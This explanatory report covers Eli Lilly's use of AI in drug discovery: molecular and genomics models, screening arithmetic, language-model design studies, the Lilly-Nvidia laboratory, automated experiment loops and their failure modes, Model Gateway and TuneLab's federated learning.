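A **graph neural network** predicts the properties of a small molecule. Its input is a graph in which each atom is a point and each bond is a line between two points. Every atom v starts with a list of numbers, hᵥ, that records its element, its charge and similar facts. The network then updates each atom from its neighbours u:

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, bond between them))

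M and U are small networks. M computes a message from each neighbour, and U combines the sum of those messages with the atom's own numbers. In ethanol, the oxygen's numbers reflect the adjacent carbon after one round and both carbons after two. After several rounds, the model pools the numbers for all the atoms and converts them into a prediction, such as how well the molecule dissolves or how likely it is to harm the liver. Training adjusts M and U to reduce the gap between the predictions and laboratory measurements, so this type of model depends directly on Lilly's records, including those of failures. Chemists can use it to score molecules that nobody has made.

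Developers train a **genomics foundation model** to predict hidden letters in a stretch of DNA, or the next letter after a given point. Training minimises the sum of −log p over those letters, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. This requires no laboratory labels beyond the sequence itself.

The model outputs these probabilities, along with lists of numbers that summarise each stretch of DNA and that other models can use. If it gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.97 and a patient's variant 0.001, the natural logarithm of the variant's probability divided by the usual letter's is about −6.9. Such a low score suggests that the variant breaks a pattern that evolution has preserved, so it may disable a gene or change how active the gene is. These scores can help researchers choose targets, but evolution preserves what matters for having children,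 and many of the diseases Lilly treats begin later in life. A variant with a low score may have no medical importance, and the model may give an ordinary score to one that does.

Diffusion models and graph networks help to find a molecule for a target that scientists have already chosen. Genomics models can help to choose the target, and a mistake in that choice may go unnoticed until Phase 2. According to Nvidia, Ricks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that target discovery was the next challenge for AI. He described "the holy grail" as combining target discovery with the search for molecules and modelling the whole system at once.

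### More molecules than particles?

Fuchs claims that there are more drug-like molecules than particles in the observable universe. By the usual estimates, he is wrong by a factor of 10²⁰, since there are about 10⁶⁰ such molecules and 10⁸⁰ particles. The particle estimate counts only atoms, and including photons would widen the gap.

Estimates of chemical space vary because nobody can count the molecules, so researchers have to choose how large a drug-like molecule may be, which elements it may contain, and whether to include molecules that would fall apart or that no chemist could make. Small changes to these rules have huge effects. If each additional atom multiplies the number of possible molecules by 100, there are 10⁶⁰ molecules with 30 atoms (not counting hydrogen). If it multiplies the number by only 10, there are 10³⁰. Fuchs is about right if the factor is 100 and the limit is 40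 atoms, which gives a total of 10⁸⁰.

Whatever the exact size of chemical space, even the 6 billion molecules that Wadell and colleagues used are a tiny fraction of it, so a model has to generalise far beyond its examples. Its predictions become less reliable as molecules differ more from those examples, so they are least reliable for the most original molecules, which Fuchs finds most exciting.

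### Scoring a billion molecules

Lilly's claim that its scientists can evaluate billions of molecules on LillyPod is plausible if each evaluation is quick. Wadell and colleagues screened 90 million molecules for battery solvents in eight hours on eight of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, LillyPod could screen about 1.4 billion molecules an hour.

More careful calculations take far longer. Hu, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling*, report that one quantum-mechanical estimate of binding takes tens of minutes. Free energy perturbation, a more accurate method that simulates how binding changes when chemists alter a molecule, can take several GPU-hours per calculation. At two GPU-hours each, a billion such calculations would occupy all of LillyPod for about 225 years. Lilly can therefore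 score billions of molecules only roughly and must save the better methods for a short list.

The wet lab's figure of 2,000 molecules per target per year applies to molecules that chemists have to make one by one. Large drug companies also keep collections of existing compounds. Their robots can test hundreds of thousands of these against a target in a single campaign, so the wet lab is slow mainly at testing new molecules.

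The larger difficulty is that a score is only a prediction. Suppose that a library of one billion molecules contains 10,000 true hits. A model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

- True hits flagged: 10,000 × 0.8 = 8,000
- Inactive molecules flagged: 999,990,000 × 0.001 = 999,990
- Share of flagged molecules that are real hits: 8,000 ÷ 1,007,990 ≈ 0.8%

The model correctly classifies 99.9% of the inactive molecules, but more than 99% of the molecules it flags are false alarms because only one in every 100,000 molecules in the library is a true hit.

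The model is still very useful. If chemists make 2,000 of the flagged molecules at random, they can expect about 16 hits. If they make 2,000 from the whole library at random, they can expect 0.02, or one hit in 50 years of work. Cutting false alarms would improve the model more than finding more of the true hits. Finding every true hit would raise the share of flagged molecules that are real hits only to about 1%, whereas cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to more than 7%. To cut false alarms, a model must learn to reject molecules that look promising but don't work, so Lilly's failed experiments may be especially valuable.

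In practice, chemists start with the highest-scoring of the flagged molecules and discard any that look unstable or hard to make, which can give much better results than choosing at random. For example, researchers screened 1.3 billion compounds against KEAP1, a protein that helps cells respond to chemical stress. They scored the compounds by docking, in which a program fits each molecule into a model of the protein and estimates how well it binds. Of those they tested in the laboratory, 12% were confirmed binders, according to *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery*. However, the top scores in such a large library also include molecules scored too high by mistake. A larger library contains more good molecules but also more of these errors, so going from millions to billions may help less than expected.

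### The new fragment and Move 37

Lilly's best-known example of AI in its own chemistry is a fragment, a small piece of a larger molecule. Buehler and Reymond write in *Expanding Bioactive Fragment Space with the Generated Database GDB-13s* that new fragments can help chemists address new targets and overcome the limits of familiar series. In 2025, Fuchs told Intercontinental Exchange that, for some of Lilly's targets, internal models were proposing molecules with "new motifs the chemists haven't thought about before". In NVIDIA's *Lilly Deploys World’s Largest, Most Powerful AI Factory for Drug Discovery*, he similarly credited Lilly's foundation models with arrangements of atoms that traditional methods couldn't reach.

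In the fullest account, published in June 2026, Buntz reported that a foundation model built by Lilly had helped design a promising small molecule by proposing a new chemical fragment that improved the molecule's properties. Lilly's chemists were now reusing the fragment on other targets.

The reuse is the most persuasive detail, because chemists have little reason to repeat an idea that doesn't work. It may also mean that the fragment improves a generally useful property, such as solubility or resistance to breakdown in the liver, since a piece that helps a molecule bind to one protein will often be useless for another. This is only an inference, because none of these accounts gives the fragment's structure, the target or any measurements, and Lilly doesn't appear to have described it in a scientific paper. A company has good reason to keep a promising structure secret until it has filed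 patents, but until Lilly publishes, outsiders can't check whether the fragment was new, how much it improved the molecule, or whether a chemist would have found it anyway.

Other researchers have published more about similar work. The blog Practical Fragments (2021) described a project in which a model trained on nearly half a million fragments proposed new ones. Medicinal chemists narrowed the proposals to 741, which tended to be flatter than the fragments in the training set. The researchers acknowledged that this might reflect the historical make-up of the fragment library at the Beatson, a cancer research institute in Glasgow. A model can therefore propose new fragments that still reflect the past choices of the chemists who produced its data.

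Lilly also has more routine design software. In a conference abstract, Zabolotna (2026) describes a tool that draws on unpublished Lilly programs. The tool cuts a project's molecules at bonds that chemists know how to make, estimates how much each piece contributes to activity and other properties, and proposes new combinations. It is meant to generate routine proposals rather than surprising ones.

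Fuchs hopes AI will design surprising molecules, and compares them to the surprising moves made by DeepMind's game-playing systems. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game AlphaGo's move 37 was so strange that commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo, which won the game, estimated the chance that a human professional would choose that move at about one in 10,000.

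The comparison with AlphaGo is fair in that a model can find something good that experts would overlook. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play a game to the end and see who wins, and AlphaGo practised on millions of games with certain results. Drug designers have no such simulator and must rely on a model's estimate of how a molecule will behave in the body. A strange proposal from the model may be a discovery like Move 37 or the result of a flaw in its predictions, and chemists can tell which only by making and testing the molecule. They can measure binding within weeks but may wait years to learn whether the molecule helps patients.

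### Language models as drug designers

Fuchs told Emerj that a company that relied on language-based models would "constrain" itself. He said language models organise the work and handle documents, while molecular models, diffusion models and related systems do the designing. Four studies from 2026 are relevant to this division of labour, though they test molecule design rather than the harder task of predicting how a living cell behaves.

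Researchers at Genentech, a subsidiary of Roche, tested language models on a broad set of chemistry tasks. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (Chennakesavalu, Shmilovich and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.6, and Qwen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen, called Aspen, on many of the tasks by rewarding it for good answers.

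| Task | Qwen | Aspen | GPT and Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule that meets every requirement (up to eight) | 9% | 21% | 19–20% |
| Recognise a chemical substructure | 88% | 96% | 95–97% |
| Convert a molecule's systematic name into its structure | 1% | 2% | 55% (Opus 4.6) |

The models were good at reading structures and much worse at satisfying several requirements at once, which is the main difficulty in improving a lead compound. They were also weak at predicting experimental results. For solubility, every model did worse than it would have by always guessing the average. This supports Fuchs, because solubility depends on measurements that are scarce in text. On the other hand, newer models generally beat older ones. In a simulated project, each model had 20 attempts to improve a molecule's docking score against an enzyme whose name the researchers withheld. The later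 version did better in all three model families. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can do at the end of 2026.

Hu and colleagues, also at Genentech, then trained a language model with 35 billion parameters to improve molecules. They started with simple tasks that a computer can check almost instantly, such as changing a molecule's oiliness while keeping other properties within limits. They then added docking tasks, which take seconds to score. In the final test, they used a slower quantum-mechanical method to estimate how well the model's molecules would bind. The model beat much larger frontier models, including some that had been trained extensively on small-molecule tasks. Training only on the harder tasks worked poorly.

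This result blurs Fuchs's distinction between language models and dedicated ones, because the model was both. Its training set it apart from its larger rivals, which suggests that specialised training matters more for Lilly than avoiding language models. However, the test used calculated binding and did not require anyone to make the molecules.

Fuchs's division of labour is common in new systems. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in which a language model chooses among specialised tools for docking, structure prediction and toxicity, and the tools do the calculations. Several of the researchers work at Nvidia. They compared three set-ups on 22 tasks, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol: their agent, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, and a simpler arrangement that called the same kinds of tool directly. Their agent had the highest average score,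 but the simpler arrangement was cheaper and faster. Another OpenAI model marked the answers, so the scores reflect an AI's judgement of the answers, not whether the molecules worked.

The most realistic test used records from real drug projects. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) replayed nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 one starting molecule and four measured variants, and withheld everything the companies had made later. Over five rounds, the agent either designed molecules itself or used REINVENT 4, a dedicated molecule generator. Six of the nine projects reached their goals, according to the scoring models' predictions.

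The language model reached the goal more often than the dedicated generator, REINVENT 4, using a quarter to a ninth as many operations. REINVENT 4 explored a wider range of molecules, which would help a project that needed to move away from its starting chemistry. Four chemists compared the agent's proposals with the companies' real compounds and couldn't tell them apart, though they found the agent's reasoning incomplete. On this evidence, Fuchs was too pessimistic about language models as designers of small molecules.

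The projects that fell short support the other half of his argument. In one GSK project, the solubility goal was outside the range of the scoring model's training data. In a Sanofi project on renin, an enzyme that helps to control blood pressure, the scoring model's predictions correlated only weakly with the measured activity of the withheld compounds. Llompart and colleagues concluded that success depended on the predictive models rather than on which system designed the molecules. The renin project needed a more reliable way to predict activity, and probably more measurements to train it on, so a better language model would have done little to help.

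## The Nvidia lab and the plan for automated laboratories

Lilly's most prominent plan for producing more measurements is the laboratory it announced with Nvidia on 12 January 2026. The companies intend to have Lilly's chemists and biologists work alongside Nvidia's engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and to connect their models to automated laboratories that can run around the clock. Nvidia reports that Ricks, speaking with Huang that day, compared the discovery of each small molecule to "a work of art" and hoped to turn it into an engineering problem.

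### Up to $1 billion

Lilly and Nvidia will together invest up to $1 billion over five years in staff, infrastructure and computing, according to a press release (NVIDIA, 2026). They will build the lab's models with BioNeMo, Nvidia's software for biology and chemistry, and plan to use Vera Rubin, the generation of hardware after LillyPod's.

Some news reports described the commitment differently. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) suggests that Nvidia is paying the full amount, although the article adds that Nvidia called it a joint investment. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Nvidia tag on partnership with new AI co-innovation lab, $1B investment* (2026) gives the figure as more than $1 billion. That figure probably came from Kimberly Powell, who runs Nvidia's healthcare business. According to pharmaphorum's *NVIDIA announces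 Lilly, Thermo Fisher collaborations at JPM*, Powell told journalists at a briefing that the commitment was "over a billion dollars", but later in the same briefing said simply a billion. The written release is the better guide. It says "up to" $1 billion, as does an Eli Lilly job advertisement for the lab, so the companies could spend far less and still keep their promise.

The maximum comes to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Lilly's 2025 revenue even if Lilly paid all of it. Lilly advertised an AI scientist job at the lab with a salary of $168,000 to $268,400. If an average employee costs twice the midpoint of that range, including benefits and laboratory space, 100 people would cost about $44 million a year. That would leave most of the maximum for computers and equipment.

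Neither company has said how they will split the cost or how they will value contributions in kind. Fierce Biotech notes that Nvidia's share includes time on DGX Cloud, its service for renting out computers. That time is worth much more at the price customers pay than at Nvidia's cost. Any money Lilly spends on Nvidia's hardware also becomes Nvidia's revenue, so the announced $1 billion investment could cost the two companies considerably less in total.

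### What each company brings and gains

Fuchs told Buntz that Nvidia brings people who are used to building very large models, while Lilly brings deep expertise in AI for drug discovery. Lilly also contributes its laboratories. Rau described the goals to Fierce Biotech in very broad terms, as putting Lilly's top scientists together with Nvidia's top model builders and seeing what happens.

BioNeMo gives the two groups shared tools. It includes open models for predicting the shapes of RNA molecules and the toxicity of compounds, along with datasets and instructions for training new models. Another model, ReaSyn v2, checks whether an AI-designed molecule would be practical to make. NVIDIA (2026) promotes the platform for "lab-in-the-loop" work, in which experimental results go back into the models. Because much of BioNeMo is open, Lilly's competitors can use it too.

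Lilly therefore gains mainly from the engineers' time, since few people have trained very large models and most of them work for technology companies. Huang said he wanted the lab to be big enough to attract people who want careers that combine computing and drug discovery. Such people might hesitate to join a drug company in Indianapolis.

Nvidia gains a demanding customer and learns in detail what drug researchers need. It can use that knowledge in products for Roche, Bristol Myers Squibb and other customers, which is a risk for Lilly. The announcement doesn't settle who will own the models the two teams build together. Lilly plans to train them on its own experimental data, which competitors would lack even if they had the same software and chips.

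### Whether the lab has opened

Powell said in January that the companies expected to open the lab by the end of March 2026, and TechTarget reported that it would be at an undisclosed location in South San Francisco. NVIDIA still called the lab "upcoming" in late February, when Lilly opened LillyPod. In an undated job advertisement, Lilly says the companies are "launching" the lab and that the post is based at a "Silicon Valley Hub", where staff would work three days a week. The hub may not be the planned site, since South San Francisco is a little north of what most people call Silicon Valley.

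Neither company appears to have announced the lab's opening or published a result from it by early December 2026. The staff may well be working already. Powell said in January that both teams had the computers they needed to begin, so they didn't need to wait for a building or for Vera Rubin. A drug project rarely produces anything publishable in its first year, so the lack of results after 11 months is weak evidence about how well the lab will do.

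### One turn of the loop

The lab first aims to build what Nvidia and Lilly call a continuous learning system. Models in the dry lab choose experiments, Lilly's agentic wet labs carry them out, and the results are used to improve the models. The companies call this a "scientist-in-the-loop" framework, but they haven't published a list of the decisions scientists will approve. Laboratories of this kind usually follow the design-make-test-analyse cycle that chemists have long used to improve lead compounds.

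In the **design** step, a generator proposes thousands of variants of a molecule. Specialised models predict how strongly each would bind to the target, how well it would dissolve and whether it might be toxic. Software then discards variants that would be too hard to make and selects a batch of perhaps 50. The scientist who set the goals then reviews the batch and removes any molecule that looks unstable or dangerous, or that another company has patented.

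To make each molecule, planning software works backwards from it to ingredients the laboratory has in stock, then converts the recipe into instructions for the instruments. Robots measure, mix, heat and purify. An instrument then weighs the product's molecules to check that they have the expected mass. A chemist should approve any recipe that involves a hazardous reaction, and often has to fix recipes that fail. Robots handle liquids well, but many reactions produce sticky solids that block tubes.

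For the **test** step, robots dilute each compound to a series of concentrations and add it to small wells containing the target protein or living cells. A detector then measures the response. Software can schedule the cheap tests first and skip the expensive ones for compounds that have already failed. The most important job is choosing a test, or assay, whose results are relevant to the disease, and scientists must do this before any of the other work starts.

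In the **analyse** step, software fits a curve to the readings and calculates each compound's potency. It rejects any plate on which known compounds gave the wrong result, then retrains the models with the new data. A scientist judges whether the results are believable and decides whether to continue, change the goals or stop the project.

The time saved depends on which step is slow. Suppose a round takes 21 days: two for design, 14 for making, four for testing and one for analysis. If AI cut design and analysis to almost nothing, the round would still take 18 days, and the team would complete about 20 rounds a year instead of 17. If robots also halved the time for making and testing, a round would take nine days and the team could complete 40. In June, a speaker on an industry panel similarly said that the bottleneck was moving from reasoning about existing literature to running new experiments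 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Instruments that people now use only in office hours could do at most about four times as much work by running day and night, since a week has 168 hours and a normal working week has about 40. Experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow and for suppliers to deliver ingredients during the day.

Human approval also takes time. If a round of experiments ends at 6 p.m. on Friday and the next needs a signature, the robots will be idle for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Teams can avoid this by approving a class of experiments in advance, such as familiar reactions in small quantities below a spending limit, and requiring a person's approval only for the rest. Wider limits allow a mistake to spread further before anyone notices it.

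Lilly's two technology leaders differ somewhat on the long-term role of scientists. Fuchs told Fierce Biotech that AI is still software without a will of its own, and that people must supply the curiosity that directs it. Rau thought that, with Lilly's data and automated laboratories, AI could eventually do almost everything a human scientist does.

### Choosing the next experiment

A round has room for only so many molecules, so the software needs a rule for choosing them. It could always take those with the highest predicted value, but the search would then stay close to chemistry that the model already knows. A common alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty:

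score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

The number k sets how much weight the team gives to exploring. Suppose k is 1 and the value is potency on a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit means a molecule works at a tenth of the concentration.

| Molecule | Predicted potency | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| B | 6.6 | 0.8 | 7.4 |

The laboratory makes B first, even though the model predicts that A is more potent. If the model's errors follow a bell curve and the uncertainty is one standard deviation, there is about a 69% chance that A is the more potent of the two. But if the project needs a potency of 7.5, B has about a 13% chance of reaching it, compared with about 0.6% for A, so B is the better choice when a project needs exceptional potency, although A is safer. If k were below about 0.67, the laboratory would make A first, so a cautious team can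 end up running a different experiment from the same predictions.

Suppose the laboratory then measures B at 6.5, with a typical measurement error of 0.3. The model's estimate for B moves to about 6.5, its uncertainty falls to about 0.3, and B's score drops to 6.8. A now has the higher score, so the laboratory tests it next. The disappointing result for B is still useful because the model also uses it to adjust its predictions for similar molecules.

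Robots test molecules in batches, which complicates the choice. The 50 highest scores might belong to 50 close relatives of B, and testing them all would improve the model little more than testing a few. Software can avoid this by choosing one molecule, treating its predicted value as if it were a result, and recalculating the uncertainties before choosing the next.

The method also depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differ. If the models were all trained on the same company's past projects, their predictions for an unfamiliar molecule may be similar but all wrong. The software would then give that molecule a small bonus when it should have given it a large one.

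### Lilly's earlier robotic lab in San Diego

Lilly had tried to close the same loop before Fuchs arrived. In 2020 it opened the Lilly Life Sciences Studio in San Diego with Strateos, a company that ran robotic laboratories over the internet. World Pharma Today's *Eli Lilly and Company in Collaboration with Strateos Launch Remote-Controlled Robotic Cloud* reports that Lilly designed the laboratory as part of a $90 million San Diego expansion dating from 2017. The laboratory had more than 100 instruments and storage for over 5 million compounds in 11,500 square feet.

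Scientists controlled the experiments through a web page. The system could make, purify and test compounds. Strateos was to operate the laboratory and open it to other drug companies and researchers. Its chief executive, Mark Fischer-Colbrie, said adding automated chemistry to the company's existing biology service would allow a complete design-make-test-analyse cycle.

Much of what Lilly and Nvidia announced in 2026 was already in the 2020 plan, including the term "closed-loop". The main change is that AI agents are meant to propose the experiments in the new laboratories and learn from the results, whereas in San Diego scientists chose the experiments and sent instructions to the robots remotely.

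It is unclear whether the San Diego laboratory still runs in its original form or whether Strateos is still involved. Automated experimentation doesn't seem to have become Lilly's normal way of working. Six years after the laboratory opened, Fierce Biotech described the company's interest in automated laboratories as "budding". Lilly's job advertisement *Advisor*, for a research post in San Diego, describes a team called Frontier AI that is "rebuilding" the design-make-test-analyse cycle "from the ground up" with foundation models, AI agents and robotics. This suggests that the first version didn't do everything Lilly wanted.

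### Model Gateway

An agent that designs molecules needs access to the specialised models that score them. Lilly has many such models, and until recently their owners managed them separately. Researchers had trouble finding the right model, and two people could get different answers by using different versions of it. *Model Gateway*, a December 2025 paper by Lilly engineers Wu and Morin, describes the software the company used to address these problems.

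Model Gateway catalogues models and runs jobs on them. Each model's entry gives its name, a description, its available versions and a list of people who may use it. An AI agent can read the descriptions and choose a model for its task. It then submits a molecule, receives a job number and collects the answer later, so it can do other work in the meantime. Jobs run in the order they arrive, and the system adds computers when the queue grows.

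A model's owner can also combine several models into a "consensus" model, using a formula they write. New models are private by default, and the software logs each request, which should help people trace a bad decision back to the prediction behind it.

An agent chooses models by their written descriptions, so a vague or outdated description could lead it to the wrong model. Owners can also change the default version for everyone at once. This saves scientists from editing their own programs, but a change halfway through a project may mean that scores from before and after aren't comparable.

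Wu and Morin tested how many programs could use the system at the same time. Each simulated client submitted the same molecule, caffeine, to a consensus model for liver cells.

| Simultaneous clients | Successful submissions | Typical response time for a submission | Successful requests for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.6 seconds | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 24 seconds | 100% |
| 100,000 | about 1% | 221 seconds | 100% |

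With 10,000 simultaneous clients, the system had no failures, but it was slow and handled fewer submissions per second than with 1,000. With 100,000 clients, it rejected nearly everything. The limit is somewhere in between, where Wu and Morin reported no tests. They used a small test system and expect a larger one to do better. Lilly has just over 50,000 employees, so a capacity of 10,000 simultaneous clients is plenty if people submit requests themselves, but it may be too few if every scientist has a team of agents submitting requests all day.

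With 10,000 clients, Model Gateway took in 376 submissions per second. At that rate, a billion molecules would take about 31 days just to submit if each submission contained one molecule. Screens of that size need large batches or a different system. Model Gateway is better suited to agents that submit modest numbers of molecules.

None of this measures the quality of the predictions or of any drug, and the software would have passed the test even if every answer about caffeine had been wrong. Wu and Morin also listed an important part of the loop as future work, in which the system would use laboratory data to retrain models and put them into use automatically. So in late 2025, Lilly had published a way for agents to run models, but this platform did not yet learn from experiments by itself.

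### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have published a result from a loop of this kind. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked the model to make protein more cheaply. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the experiment and several other automated laboratories.

The method was cell-free protein synthesis. Scientists usually make a protein by growing living cells that produce it. Here, they take the necessary machinery out of the cells and mix it in a well with DNA, an energy source and other ingredients. The yield and cost depend on the recipe, and the number of possible recipes is enormous. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions,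 the production cost was 40% below a published benchmark.

This is good evidence that a general language model can plan experiments, read the results and improve on them. However, the comparison with a benchmark doesn't separate the model's skill from the number of attempts. A fairer test of GPT-5's skill would be to give a conventional optimisation program the same laboratory and the same 36,000 reactions.

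Lilly's task is harder. Ginkgo's robots could make each new recipe by mixing ingredients they already had. Its plates hold 384 samples each, so 36,000 reactions would fit on 94 plates if none were repeated. A new drug molecule needs its own chemical synthesis, often with several steps. At Lilly's figure of about 2,000 molecules per target per year, making 36,000 molecules for one target would take 18 years. The Ginkgo project also had a single goal that the robots could measure directly, while a drug must meet many requirements, some of which can only be tested in patients.

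Recursion's laboratory in Salt Lake City is similar. Its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, but these experiments consist of treating cells and photographing them. Automation is most advanced where robots can work with materials that are already available. An agentic laboratory could soon help Lilly choose cell conditions, antibody sequences or combinations of existing compounds, but small-molecule synthesis will probably remain slower.

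Better models could also reduce the number of experiments needed. Josh Meier, chief executive of the AI company Chai Discovery, told the June panel that success rates in antibody design had risen from one in 1,000 to between 10% and 15% within a few years. At the new rate, a laboratory has to test about seven to ten designs to find one that works. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. In Beam's view, brute force yields a slightly better drug. Lilly could earn billions of dollars from such a drug, so the objection matters less to a company than to a scientist hoping for a breakthrough.

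### How automated loops go wrong

Every measurement contains some random error, so a loop that always pursues the best result will also select for favorable errors. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 molecules that all have a true potency of 6.0 on a log scale, with a measurement error of 0.3, roughly a factor of two. The best reading will be around 7.0, which makes that molecule look ten times as potent as the others. If the software retrains its models on the raw readings, it may devote the next round to similar molecules.

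The remedy is to measure the best molecules again. On a second test, the molecule that scored high by luck will probably score close to 6.0. Retesting the top 50 adds only 5% to the number of tests. Averaging four measurements halves the random error but quadruples the work, so laboratories save it for important molecules.

Instruments break down as well. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes new materials with robots and an AI agent that plans the experiments. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the whole process stops. The system alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep but can log in remotely and check the laboratory's cameras.

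Hidden faults can do more damage than faults that stop the robots. On a 384-well plate, for example, each of 16 tips fills a row of 24 wells. If one tip is partly blocked and delivers half the intended dose, the 24 molecules in its row will look about half as potent as they are. If the software has put a whole family of related molecules in that row, it may permanently drop the family. Laboratories guard against this by placing molecules at random and including compounds with known results on every plate.

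Nvidia and the instrument maker Thermo Fisher are working on AI agents that check data as the instruments produce them, flag anomalies and recommend changes before the next run, according to pharmaphorum. The agents should catch many faults, but they could also hide discoveries, because a molecule that works far better than expected, the kind Fuchs particularly hopes for, looks much like an error. A well-designed system would therefore repeat a surprising measurement and keep both results.

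Flaws in an assay are harder to deal with, because the models in a loop can learn to exploit them. In many assays, a well gets brighter the more the compound affects the target. Some molecules glow by themselves and appear active without touching the target. Others clump together and interfere with almost any protein. In an ordinary screen, chemists remove these molecules. In a loop, the models learn which structures raise the reading and propose more of them, so after several rounds the laboratory may be designing molecules that glow rather than molecules that affect the target.

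Repeating the assay does not help here, since a glowing molecule will glow every time. The laboratory needs a second test that works on a different physical principle, such as directly measuring whether the molecule binds to the protein. Scientists also have to run it early, because if they test only the final few molecules, they may find that the loop has been heading in the wrong direction for months.

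Software can also misread good data. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days without human help. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers later corrected the paper. The robots' speed made the problem worse because people had dozens of results to check at once.

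An automated loop improves molecules only against the assays that scientists give it, so if those assays misrepresent the disease, faster rounds won't prevent a failure in Phase 2. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, told Scientific American that a field in which 90% of attempts fail can either automate and run many more experiments at the same failure rate or build a more accurate model of the disease. His institute has chosen the second option, though it also uses robots.

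## Sharing models with smaller companies and buying in others' work

Lilly can also learn from other companies' experiments through TuneLab, where small biotechnology companies use prediction models built from Lilly's records and, in return, let those models train on the companies' data. Lilly pays AI companies for design tools and new molecules, though it will owe most of the money only if the work succeeds.

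### What members receive and give

TuneLab started with 18 models, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*. They now form two families. ChemLab makes more than 30 ADMET predictions for a small molecule written in SMILES notation. AbLab makes more than 15 predictions about an antibody's "developability" from its amino-acid sequences, according to *Advance Preclinical Drug Discovery with Lilly TuneLab in LiveDesign*, from the software company Schrödinger. An antibody that binds its target perfectly can still be a poor drug because it clumps in the vial or is too thick to inject.

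One ChemLab prediction concerns hERG, a channel in heart muscle. A drug that blocks it can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so a warning is most useful before chemists spend weeks making the molecule.

Selected companies get free access to Lilly's models in exchange for data, and Lilly claims no rights to their drugs. Revvity Signals, a laboratory software firm, sets out the terms for its customers in *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026). A company working on small molecules must contribute at least 1,000 experimental results a year, which could be 200 molecules with five measurements each. An antibody company must contribute at least one type of measurement for 125 antibodies. A start-up can use results it already has, including those from failed molecules. Members must also disclose their experimental protocols. The free software licences last a year, and Revvity charges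 for predictions beyond a starting allowance.

Eli Lilly estimates that the data behind the first models cost more than $1 billion and came from hundreds of thousands of molecules. If there were 500,000, the average was about $2,000 a molecule, which is plausible for making a compound and running several tests on it. The estimate measures what Lilly spent, not what the data would sell for. Lilly ran the experiments to develop its own drugs and would have spent the money without TuneLab.

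About a dozen start-ups had joined TuneLab when it launched in September 2025. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Lilly had received more than 600 applications and accepted about 50. In June the Financial Times put the number of collaborating biotech companies at about 100, according to a summary by AI Directory. The April and June counts may use different definitions, but TuneLab has clearly grown.

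It could grow much further, because Lilly now offers the models inside software that chemists already use. Schrödinger announced such an arrangement in January 2026, and Collaborative Drug Discovery (2026) followed in May. Benchling, which has more than 1,300 biotech customers, also offers the models (Trivedi, *Lilly TuneLab pharma-powered AI models now in Benchling*).

TuneLab also includes other companies' work. The AI company insitro is using Lilly's data to build models that predict how small molecules behave in living animals. Goodwin (2025), a law firm that advised insitro, says insitro, Lilly and both companies' partners will be able to use the results.

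### One round of federated learning

Smaller companies would not join TuneLab if they had to hand over unpatented molecules to a large competitor. TuneLab therefore uses federated learning, which sends the model to each company for training so that the data stay where they are. A third party, Rhino Federated Computing, hosts the training on a platform that runs on Nvidia's FLARE software (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*).

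In each round, the central server sends every company a copy of the current model. Each company trains its copy on its own records, behind its own security, and sends back only the changed parameters, or weights. The server combines these into a new shared model for the next round. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

The standard way to combine the copies is federated averaging, which researchers at Google proposed in 2017:

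new weight = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is a weight in company k's copy after training, nₖ is the number of records the company trained on, and n is the total for all companies. Suppose three companies have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one particular weight has become 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 in their copies:

(0.6 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.80) + (0.1 × 0.20) = 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.56

The server repeats this for every weight in the model, often millions of them. A plain average would give 0.50, because the smallest company would count as much as the largest.

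Averaging makes sense only because all the copies started the round with identical weights. If the weight began at 0.45, the companies changed it by +0.05, +0.35 and −0.25. Adding the weighted average of those changes, +0.11, to 0.45 again gives 0.56. Two models trained separately from the start could make equally good predictions with completely different weights, and averaging those weights would probably produce a useless model.

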